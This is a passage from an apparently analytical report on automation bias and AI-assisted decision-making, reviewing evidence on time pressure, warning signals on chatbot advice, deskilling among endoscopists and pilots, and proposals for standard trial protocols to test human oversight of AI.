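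Holding people accountable for accuracy probably reduces automation bias, but there is little evidence for this, and most of it comes from students. In a trial with students, accountability could remove a modest bias. The results from pilots give little reason to expect the same among professionals.

### Time pressure

Under time pressure, each check takes up a larger share of the available time, so the model predicts that people will rely on the aid more. Time pressure may also make their checks less effective.

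Rosbach and colleagues varied time pressure as well as AI assistance in their pathology experiment. Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. In each of the two rounds, participants estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, ten at their own pace and ten against a ten-second countdown. The researchers randomised the order and balanced the two sets of images for difficulty. The AI's cell counts were highly accurate on about half the images and had substantial errors on the rest.

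| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Weight given to the AI's prediction (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Harmful switches | 19 of 280 estimates | 19 of 280 estimates |
| Average error after a harmful switch | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The AI reduced the experts' average error by 1.8 points without the countdown and by 3.1 points with it, though the difference between these two reductions could be due to chance. The experts gave the AI's prediction more weight when they were short of time, and this increase was statistically significant.

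Harmful switches were no more common under time pressure, but with only 19 of them in each condition, the study could have missed a rise from 7 to about 11 per cent of estimates. Estimates after a harmful switch were 8.4 points further from the truth under time pressure, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude from this that time pressure made automation bias more severe. But the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points either way, so it could be due to chance.

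The experiment also shows how much an aid's apparent benefit can depend on the measure. The experts' estimates crossed the 25 per cent threshold to the AI's side 67 times. In 38 of these cases a correct answer became incorrect, and in 29 an incorrect answer became correct. By that count, following the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though the average estimate moved closer to the truth.

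More experienced experts gave the AI less weight, as did those who were more confident when working alone. Both groups could have rejected good predictions as well as bad ones. All participants saw visual explanations of the AI's predictions, which may have increased their trust. They worked against a countdown for each image, whereas the pressure on pathologists usually comes from a large number of cases.

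Earlier research on time pressure had given mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues mention one study in which people relied more on automation when time was short, and cite Rieger and Manzey's *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (2020) for the opposite finding. In Rieger and Manzey's two experiments, participants screened X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, with a highly reliable aid, a less reliable one or none. Time pressure harmed performance with and without an aid when the advice came before people's own inspection, but only without an aid when the advice came afterwards.

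These results concern performance, which can fall without any change in reliance. Salatino and colleagues instead emphasise that participants in the same experiments agreed with many incorrect recommendations. Both descriptions could be true, since people can accept many of an aid's errors and still use it less than they should. In most conditions, people with an aid did worse than the aid would have done alone, and time pressure never improved their performance. If time pressure had made them rely much more on the highly reliable aid, their scores might have moved closer to the aid's.

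Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment tested whether time pressure increases reliance. Participants saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. They changed their answer in 17.7 per cent of trials with two seconds and 14.8 per cent with ten. Part of this increase arose because people with less time made more mistakes on their own, so they disagreed more often with an accurate system and had more occasions to change their answer.

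When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44 per cent of its starting level in the two-second condition, 45 per cent in the five-second and 31 per cent in the ten-second. These differences were not statistically significant, and each person saw only two wrong verdicts at each speed, so they are weak evidence that time pressure does harm. An earlier version of the experiment, with easier faces, produced a similar pattern but no significant effects despite a large sample.

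Participants' confidence in their first answer was a clearer guide to whether they switched to the system's. When the system was wrong, they switched to its answer in 33 per cent of trials where their first answer was a guess, and in 7 per cent of those where they were "definitely" sure. These rates underestimate how often participants switched when they could, because they include trials in which their first answer already matched the system's wrong answer.

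There is moderately good evidence that time pressure makes people give more weight to advice, at least when they have formed an answer first. It is unsettled whether time pressure also makes them switch more often from a right answer to a wrong one. It could even make the harm measured in a trial look smaller, because people in a hurry may also make more mistakes without the aid. If hurrying lowers their unaided accuracy from 75 to 55 per cent on the cases where the aid is wrong, they have fewer correct answers to lose, so the aid may reduce their accuracy by less even though they rely on it more.

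### A warning light for doubtful advice

If people can't check everything, an aid could show them where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians. As in Qazi's earlier trial, the physicians worked on six vignettes and could consult recommendations from a chatbot, this time ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

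A randomly chosen group of physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The case ratings were based on the average of three other language models from different families. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the answers. The group that saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9).

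If the whole benefit came from the three vignettes with wrong recommendations, it was about 15 points on each. The overall benefit is roughly half the 14-point gap between flawed and error-free advice in Qazi's earlier trial. If the two trials are comparable, signals of this kind could greatly reduce a large effect and eliminate a modest one.

But the signals may have worked by showing physicians where the errors were. The researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, and three other capable models would probably have detected most of them. A physician could then have scored better by distrusting any recommendation with a red light, without examining the others more carefully or getting better at spotting mistakes.

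The benchmark figure is a less likely cause of the improvement. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so unless ChatGPT had also done very badly on the benchmark, the figure would have encouraged physicians to trust the recommendations too much. Earlier experiments on telling people how accurate an aid is had mixed results. Schuler describes a combat-identification experiment in which people relied on an aid more appropriately when they knew how often its warnings were right. In another experiment, knowing the share of malfunctions that the automation would catch did not improve performance.

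A light that flags errors would be valuable in a hospital, whatever the psychological explanation, but it may not flag the errors that chatbots make on their own. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose a chatbot is wrong in ten cases out of 100, and a physician checks only the cases that other models flag. If they flag eight of the ten errors, she could miss as few as two. If they flag only three because they make the same mistakes, seven errors reach her with a green light, and she may accept those more readily than she would have with no light.

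Researchers could separate these explanations by giving one group only the benchmark figure and another only the traffic lights, and by using errors that the chatbot made on its own. The most informative cases would be those in which the recommendation is wrong but the light is green. If physicians with the lights still did better on those cases than physicians without them, the lights would have made them more careful. If they did worse, they would have relied too much on the lights, as people do with other automated aids.

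## Whether people lose the skill to supervise

Most trials of wrong advice last an hour or two, which is too short for the aid to affect people's skills. Hospitals and airlines use aids for years. Over that time people may start checking less while the aid is running, as in the monitoring experiments, and they may also become less able to do the task themselves. Resuming the checks would not make up for lost skill, because a pathologist who has forgotten what a rare tumour looks like can examine every slide and still miss it.

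Losing skill at a task would weaken supervision, since that skill is clinicians' most plausible protection against wrong advice. Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, warns that relying on AI may weaken people's skills even when they are not using it, which would make them worse at detecting its errors. Bainbridge predicted much the same for plant operators in 1983, but there is still little long-term evidence.

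### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) drew the most attention to this problem. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. Because the clinics were taking part in a randomised trial, the software was on for some dates and off for others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers later used the clinics' records to compare unaided examinations from roughly three months before the software arrived with those from three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies with the software in place.

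Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). That is a fall of six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

The study's main weakness is that it was observational. It had no comparison clinics working without AI over the same months, so any other change that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each patient, and the researchers had no data on how long the inspections took. The new patients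 may also have been less likely to have adenomas, and the researchers did not know why 37 per cent of the patients had been referred.

The patients' ages cannot explain much of the fall. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 per cent of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by nearly 30 percentage points to lower the detection rate by six points. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which suggests a much smaller shift. The later period also included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, and adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result.

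The fall was uneven, however. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five women doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men, and the men's fall could be due to chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, the women would have found adenomas in about 26 more patients and the men in about 14 more, so the five women account for roughly two-thirds of the shortfall. Rates also fell furthest at the two clinics where they had been highest. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since an unusually good few months will probably not be repeated.

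The results with the software on are also puzzling. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of these examinations, compared with 28.4 per cent when they worked unaided a few months earlier, although the difference could be chance. In 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by 8.1 points on average. If doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the rate with AI should have been well above 28.4 per cent. Haste, patients with fewer adenomas, or doctors becoming less watchful all the time would have lowered detection both with and without AI.

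If the decline is real, trials in which doctors alternate between working with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, because the doctors' unaided performance would already have dropped. In their study, detection with the software was 2.9 percentage points higher than in unaided examinations in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than before the software arrived.

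Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious in their published reply to letters about the study, where they described the work as a source of hypotheses and called for trials to determine whether the effect is genuine. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may simply be reallocating skill. With software to prompt them, doctors might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what a growth is. On this view, the change is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills doctors need when the software fails. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with it switched off.

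### Two studies that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is a quicker measure because no laboratory has to confirm what the polyp is.

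| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen: 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did detectably worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall of about five points, so the study is evidence against a decline as large as the Polish one but can't rule out a smaller one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it. If they were paying little attention to it, they had few chances to become dependent on it.

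Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies to timing. Researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work while the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. In the Norwegian study, the experienced doctors' last-phase examinations took place on average about four months after their examinations with AI. Their skills could have declined and recovered in that time.

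If this explanation is right, the Polish doctors may not have lost a skill at all. An unaided test measures effort as well as ability. A doctor used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen may look less carefully without the software, but could recover within days of noticing the habit. A lost skill would take practice to rebuild. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support, which suggests that expectations alone can make people less watchful. Repeated tests after the software's removal would show whether the doctors had lost a skill or formed a habit, because a habit should fade faster than a skill returns.

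The other reassuring result comes from a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies there over three years and found no decline in detection in the rooms without AI. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of their patients before the AI was installed kept improving even without it, while the others showed no significant change.

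Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, and that could hide a loss of skill caused by the AI. The study had no group of doctors who never used the software, so it can't show how much the doctors who used it would have improved without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise favorable editorial on the findings, notes that the research team included developers of the software.

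Together, the colonoscopy studies make a large, lasting loss of skill look unlikely over the periods they covered. A temporary drop during the period when doctors are using the AI remains plausible, and it would matter to a patient examined on a day when the software was off.

### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' skills in scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised them.

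Their thinking skills were worse. The pilots had more frequent and more serious problems when they had to track the aircraft's position without a map display, work out the next navigation step or recognise that an instrument had failed. Those are the skills a supervisor needs most. A pilot who can hold a steady course by hand but does not notice a faulty instrument may keep to the wrong course, as the Royal Majesty's autopilot did.

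The pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these thinking tasks. Perhaps following what the automation is doing keeps the skills in use. But Casner and colleagues did not assign anyone to pay attention, so it may instead be that pilots with weaker skills find it harder to stay interested. The study also did not measure the pilots' skills before they started flying automated aircraft. It shows which skills were weak, but the inference that automation eroded them depends on the fact that pilots once had to learn them.

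Hand-flying skills may also decline. In their reply to critics, the Polish researchers cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, in which 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, but they also make far fewer landings, so the cause could be too little practice of any kind rather than automation itself. Either way, the remedy for an airline is to have pilots fly by hand more often. This would do less for the weaknesses Casner found unless the pilots also had to navigate and diagnose faults themselves.

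### Skills that people never acquire

Researchers can detect whether experienced doctors have lost a skill by testing them before and after they start using AI. Trainees who have always worked with AI may never have acquired the skill, so their records would show no decline. To detect that gap, researchers need to compare them with similar people who learned without AI.

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9 per cent before AI to 36.3 per cent after it, but the change was not significant after adjustment. The two phases were about 17 months apart on average, and the doctors were still learning the job. Because all seven used AI, we can't tell whether it helped or slowed their learning. If similar trainees without AI would have reached 42 per cent in that time, the software held these doctors back by almost six points, but if such trainees would have reached 33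 per cent, it helped them. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Experiments outside medicine have provided the missing comparison. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey to practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. One version worked like an ordinary chatbot, and another gave hints designed to help students learn without giving them the answer. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and those with the tutoring version scored 127 per cent higher.

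The students then took an exam without help. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI, while the tutoring version largely avoided this harm. Both versions used the same model, which suggests that the way students got their answers caused the difference. A good score with an aid is therefore weak evidence of what a person has learned.

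Shen and Tamkin found something similar in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without it, and the AI group averaged 50 per cent against 67 per cent for the others. With so few people, the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. The AI group was not significantly faster on the tasks.

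The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is finding and fixing faults in code. This was the part of the experiment closest to supervision, since a programmer who reviews an AI's code has to debug it. People without the assistant ran into more errors and had to resolve them, which was probably good practice. Some people in the AI group learned well, typically those who asked the assistant for explanations or asked it conceptual questions. However, they chose to work that way, so they may have been more motivated from the start.

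Both experiments are much stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy and pilot studies, but they show only that people can learn less from a task when AI does part of it. The programmers took their quiz soon after a short session, and someone who uses the library every day for a year might catch up. Neither experiment tested whether people who had learned with AI were worse at spotting its mistakes.

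The distinction matters to employers because the remedies differ. An experienced doctor who has become rusty may need only occasional sessions without the software. A trainee needs enough unaided work to build the skill, which may mean delaying access to the aid. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes an editorial suggesting that AI could become a crutch in colonoscopy, hiding trainees' lack of skill until they have to work without it. The school experiment suggests that learners could instead be given an aid that withholds the answer.

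### A trial that could settle it

Researchers would have to assign an aid at random and leave it in place for months to find out whether using it makes people worse supervisors. One group of clinics would get the software and a similar group would work without it, a comparison the Polish study lacked. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works with AI in one period and without it in another. Separate groups would be safer for this question, because a skill lost in one period may not return in time for the next.

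Every doctor would take an unaided test at the start, at the end and again some weeks after the aid was removed. The last test would show whether any decline was only a temporary habit. A fixed set of recorded examinations would make a better test than whichever patients arrived, although doctors may look harder when they know they are being tested. Using real patients would avoid that problem, but the trial would need many of them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, it would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group. It would need considerably more after allowing for the similarity between results from the same doctor.

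The trial would also have to test supervision directly, by giving both groups an aid with known errors and counting how many they catch. An unaided test is not a substitute, because months of use might make a doctor worse at spotting polyps but also teach her what the software tends to miss. She could then catch more of its errors than a colleague who is better at spotting polyps but has never used the software. If instead she kept her unaided skill but caught fewer errors, the problem would be over-reliance, and practising without the aid would do little to fix it.

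No published trial appears to have combined these elements by October 2026, although a recent American study had most of the necessary structure. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) describes a programme that gave polyp-detection devices to randomly selected hospitals and clinics for US veterans. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at the 42 sites with devices and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at 97 sites without them. The researchers say the effect on doctors' own skills remains undetermined, because they measured detection while the devices were available. If the 42 sites had switched the devices off for a few randomly chosen weeks, a comparison with the other 97 would have shown whether their doctors could still find as many adenomas alone.

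## What the trials' protocols leave unstandardised

Researchers who test for over-reliance have no common protocol. Each team decides how often the aid should fail, what participants hear about it beforehand and whose answers to compare with the participants' answers. The table lists these choices for eight trials. Seven appeared earlier in this report, including the West Point comparison in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The eighth is a fact-checking experiment on the online platform Prolific, in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025).

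| Trial | Participants | Wrong advice | Trust built up first? | Timing of advice | Compared with | Incentive | Feedback | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, first experiment | 80 students | 12 of 100 events | Told it could err | Advice-first | Students without the aid | – | None on missed events | Omission and commission errors |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of the last 40 cases | Yes, ten correct cases | Advice-first | Right advice, same readers | – | – | Correct BI-RADS category |
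| Bernstein and colleagues | 6 radiologists | 12 of 90 cases | Told it performed well | Advice-first | No aid, same readers | – | – | Missed cancers, unnecessary follow-ups |
| Qazi, planted errors | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 cases, one group only | No, random order | Physician's choice | Error-free AI advice | – | – | Diagnostic reasoning score |
| Qazi, traffic lights | 72 physicians | 3 of 6 cases, both groups | One group saw accuracy ratings | Physician's choice | Same advice without ratings | – | – | Diagnostic reasoning score |
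| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 young adults | About half of all advice | Told how well tested it was | Decide-first | Human adviser; cadets with public | Cadets: course points for finishing | Practice rounds only | Changes of answer |
| Hua and colleagues | 129 online participants | 8% of cases | Told it was 92% accurate | Decide-first | Own first answers | – | – | Correct face matches |
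| Agarwal and colleagues | Online workers | The AI's own errors | Saw a probability for each case | Advice-first | No AI prediction, same people | Yes | After every case | Correct classifications |

A dash marks a detail that the trial's abstract does not give.

### How each choice changes the result

No two of these trials made all the same design choices, not even Qazi's. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found a 14-point difference between flawed and error-free advice. The later trial's 7.6-point difference was between flawed advice with warning signals and the same advice without them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had access to a language model with physicians who had conventional resources. Because these are three different comparisons,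 an average of their results would not be meaningful.

A higher share of wrong advice should make people warier of each error, but it also gives errors more weight in the average score. In Qazi's first trial, where half the vignettes were flawed, the 14-point difference could mean a 28-point gap on each flawed vignette. With one error in 20 cases, the same gap would lower the average by only 1.4 points. If physicians trusted this more accurate aid so much that each error lowered their score by 40 points, the average would still fall by just 2 points. A deployed system that seldom errs could therefore be more dangerous each time it is wrong, yet barely lower the average score.

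Experimenters plant so many errors because a lower error rate would require more cases. To show each radiologist twelve wrong suggestions from a system that errs 5 per cent of the time, Dratsch would have needed 240 mammograms instead of 40.

The ten correct suggestions at the start of that experiment probably made the measured effect larger. A radiologist who began by regarding every accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely would, after ten correct suggestions out of ten, estimate the system's accuracy at 11/12, or about 92 per cent. The system was then right on only 70 per cent of the remaining mammograms. Sánchez cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, in part because the AI was simulated. Hospital software might also start with a run of correct suggestions, but its accuracy would not normally fall this much straight afterwards.

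Letting people decide before they see the aid's advice and paying them for accuracy should both make the effect smaller. The West Point cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course for completing the survey, however well they did. Only 236 of the 529 cadets invited completed it, and they may have been keener than the rest. Feedback after each case could reduce the effect if the aid often fails, because people see its errors, or increase it if the aid almost never fails, because they mostly see that it was right.

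Even trials of the same task measure different outcomes. Dratsch counted an answer as correct only if the radiologist chose the right BI-RADS category, whereas the eye-tracking experiment that AuntMinnie reported measured the share of cancers found. A radiologist who downgrades a tumour from "highly suggestive of malignancy" to "suspicious" makes an error by Dratsch's measure but has still found the cancer. Qazi's more lenient score gives points for every plausible diagnosis, for the evidence on each side and for sensible next steps, so a physician who follows wrong advice can still earn some. Even the separate score for the first-choice diagnosis gives half marks for a reasonable alternative, according to MedPath, a site that republishes trial registrations.

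Most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis use written vignettes or structured tasks, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. Vignettes may understate the harm from wrong suggestions, because the facts that contradict a wrong diagnosis may already be on the page. In a live consultation, a wrong suggestion could stop the doctor from asking the question that would have revealed those facts.

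### What guidelines and registries require

CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, extends the usual reporting checklist for randomised trials to cover clinical research on AI. Under this guideline, researchers should state which version of the system they used, what it produced, how its output contributed to decisions and what expertise its users needed. They should also describe any analysis of the system's errors or justify not having done one, but they do not have to report how often clinicians followed those errors.

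DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline for early tests in live clinical use, calls for details of how often users agreed with the system, when and why they departed from its recommendations, and whether it changed their minds. It does not call for separate agreement rates for right and wrong advice, so an overall rate of 90 per cent could mean that users rejected all of the system's errors or none of them.

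Both guidelines concern reporting, so researchers can follow them fully with any error rate or comparison. Neither requires an unaided group or a test in which the system gives wrong advice.

Registration makes researchers state their plans in advance but leaves the design to them. The entry for *Trust or Verify?* in the American Economic Association's registry gives the scoring rules, a plan for 25 physicians in each group and the smallest difference the trial was designed to detect, 8 points. The registry does not make the analysis plan public. The trial's protocol on ClinicalTrials.gov records an enrolment of 50, while the published abstract reports 44 participants. Because the trial was registered, readers can see this difference of six and ask what explains it.

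Registration also lets researchers change a plan openly. Agarwal and colleagues registered their experiment before it began, then updated the registration when they decided to test five ways of using the AI instead of four, with eight statements for each instead of ten.

### Proposals for a standard test

The AI Act has given researchers a reason to look for a standard test, because someone will have to judge whether the oversight it requires works. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a range of possible methods, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well overseers perform. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a system has a stop button and that the overseer has been trained, but finding out whether the overseer would press the button in time requires a test in which the system fails.

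The most detailed recent proposal came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things people may mean by effective oversight. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person recognises inadequate output and decides whether to override it. Synergy is the most demanding standard, because the person must intervene on bad output and trust good output well enough that person and system together do better than either alone.

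A supervisor can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose an AI is right on 90 per cent of cases and a person alone on 80. If the supervisor corrects half of the AI's errors but wrongly overrules it on 10 per cent of all cases, they are right on 85 per cent together. She has shown that she can detect errors, and the result is better than a person's alone, but the AI would have been more accurate without her. A test therefore has to specify which kind of oversight it is meant to certify.

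The framework also separates oversight of single outputs from oversight of a system's record over days or weeks. Nearly all the trials test people on single outputs. A hospital's staff might do badly on such a test and still catch a fault because a senior radiologist audits the software's results every month.

Gaube, Langer and their co-authors provide a template for documenting who monitors what and who can intervene, but not a standard experiment. They warn that compliance criteria are hard to turn into measurements and that standard methods may miss organisational factors that affect oversight.

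*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) is closer to a test, although it is mainly about AI judgement in science. Its seven steps include establishing the answer independently, introducing one known error, and comparing a neutral condition with one that asks for an audit. Human reviewers who found the error only when asked to audit would have the skill to supervise but would not be using it. If they missed it in both conditions, telling them to be more careful would probably achieve little. The procedure doesn't fix an error rate or require an unaided group, so two teams could follow all seven steps and still be unable to compare their results.

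### Accuracy at each level of the AI's confidence

Agarwal and colleagues offer a way to separate how people respond to an AI from how good the AI is. Their participants judged whether statements were true or false, and could see x, the AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. These estimates were calibrated, so about 70 per cent of the statements rated at 70 per cent were true. V(x) is the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x.

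Someone who simply copied the AI would be right with probability

max(x, 1 − x)

If x is the probability the AI gives that a statement is true, following the AI gives 90 per cent accuracy when x is 0.9. It gives the same accuracy when x is 0.1, because the AI is then equally confident that the statement is false. If V(x), people's own accuracy at that x, is lower, they would do better to follow the AI. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants fell short in this way when the AI was confident. They attribute the shortfall almost entirely to participants overrating their own information, rather than underrating the AI's.

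To predict overall accuracy, researchers multiply V(x) by the share of cases at each level and add up the results:

overall accuracy = sum of [share of cases at x × V(x)]

Two trials can seem to disagree even when their participants respond identically to the AI's estimates, because the AI in one trial gives high estimates more often than the AI in the other. Suppose people are right 65 per cent of the time when the AI's estimate is 0.5 and 90 per cent of the time when it is 0.95. If the AI gives these two estimates equally often, people will be right in 77.5 per cent of cases. If it gives 0.95 nine times out of ten and 0.5 otherwise, they will be right in 87.5 per cent.

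Agarwal and colleagues tested such predictions. They estimated V(x) from participants who each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's estimate. They then predicted accuracy under five policies, including hiding the estimates and letting the AI decide the cases on which it was confident. When participants worked under each policy, all five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the actual accuracy. Without recruiting anyone new, the researchers also used V(x) to estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o as the fact-checker, the best mix of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

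The method needs cases with known answers, enough decisions at every level of confidence, and an AI whose probabilities are calibrated or can be recalibrated from past results. The method also assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys, not its wording or the mix of cases behind it.

That assumption can fail when the person and the AI have the same information. In the extreme case, the person knows exactly what the AI knows. If both are unsure about every statement, the AI's message is 50 per cent and she is right half the time. If both are certain about every statement, but the AI's output shows only that half of them are true, the message is still 50 per cent but she is always right. In the fact-checking experiment, the correlations between human and AI assessments were only 0.13 and 0.20. A radiologist and an AI that examine the same scan may well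 overlap more.

V(x) may also change with experience. If months of confident, correct answers lead people to check less, a curve measured in a one-hour session will overestimate how well they handle the AI's errors. Many aids, including most chatbots and the gauge-monitoring aid in Skitka's experiment, also give no probability.

A further weakness, which matters more for automation bias, is that V(x) combines cases in which the AI leaned the right way with those in which it leaned the wrong way. When x is 0.95, a V(x) of 90 per cent could mean that people classify 94 per cent of the true statements correctly but only 14 per cent of the false ones, or 91 per cent of the true ones and 71 per cent of the false ones. The same V(x) could therefore describe people who miss most of the AI's errors or people who catch most of them. Researchers who want to use the method to study supervision should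 report separate curves for true and false statements.

### A minimum protocol

A few shared requirements would make most trials comparable. Some participants should work without the aid, and others should get the same advice from a person. The aid should fail at two or more rates. Researchers should report results separately for right and wrong advice and publish the data on every decision.

Trials can include an unaided condition even when the participants are busy professionals. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the baseline. It also reports that correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold. That is possible only if at most one decision in ten was accurate without the advice, so the figure is probably an odds ratio, which would mean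 a rise from, for example, 50 to 91 per cent. Reporting the percentage of accurate decisions in each condition would have made this clear.

When researchers compare advice attributed to a human with advice attributed to an automated system, they should keep the wording and the errors identical and change only the stated source, as the chest X-ray trial with 265 physicians did.

One of the two error rates should be close to that of the real system, and the same wrong-advice cases should appear at both rates so that their difficulty doesn't affect the comparison. Testing the realistic rate takes many participants. A trial needs about 150 independent decisions on wrong-advice cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 75 to 60 per cent. If each person sees 60 cases and the aid errs on 5 per cent of them, each group needs about 50 people, and more in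 practice because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

The published data should have one row per decision, with the correct answer, the advice, the person's first answer if there was one, the final answer and the case's position in the sequence. Readers could then calculate whichever measure they preferred. The West Point paper reports how often people switched to wrong advice, but with such rows a reader could also count how often their first answer had been correct, instead of estimating that from practice scores. Registries already have a place to show whether data are available. ISRCTN has boxes for the protocol, the analysis plan, the results and participants' data, but only the protocol box is ticked in its entry for an online study of AI in healthcare run from Guangzhou.

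The main objection to a single protocol is that it would fit some tasks badly. Nobody can screen a million bank transactions by hand to provide an unaided baseline. An autopilot may fail so rarely that no simulator session could reproduce the real rate. A coding agent takes hundreds of small steps, and it isn't obvious which count as advice. If researchers forced all these tasks into one design, they might get comparable numbers that are of little use for understanding the work.

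Not everything should be standardised, but trials could share a core protocol and add parts designed for each task. Skitka's monitoring experiment already had an unaided group and separate results for the events on which the aid failed. To add a condition with a person in place of the automated aid, it would need only a second crew member to call out the gauges. A bank could have unaided staff screen a random sample of transactions. Researchers who can't reproduce an autopilot's real failure rate could test two higher rates and see whether pilots miss a larger share of failures at the lower one. In a trial of a coding agent, they could plant a single fault in some of its finished programs and treat each program as one case.

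## What a systematic review would have to show about heterogeneity

A common protocol would make future trials easier to compare, but researchers have already run many trials without one. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question according to stated rules, and a meta-analysis averages their results. The reviews published so far could not establish how large automation bias is, because few trials measured the same thing and their results differ so much. Some of these differences are due to chance, and the rest are heterogeneity, which means that the true effect varies between studies.

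### What the existing reviews could do

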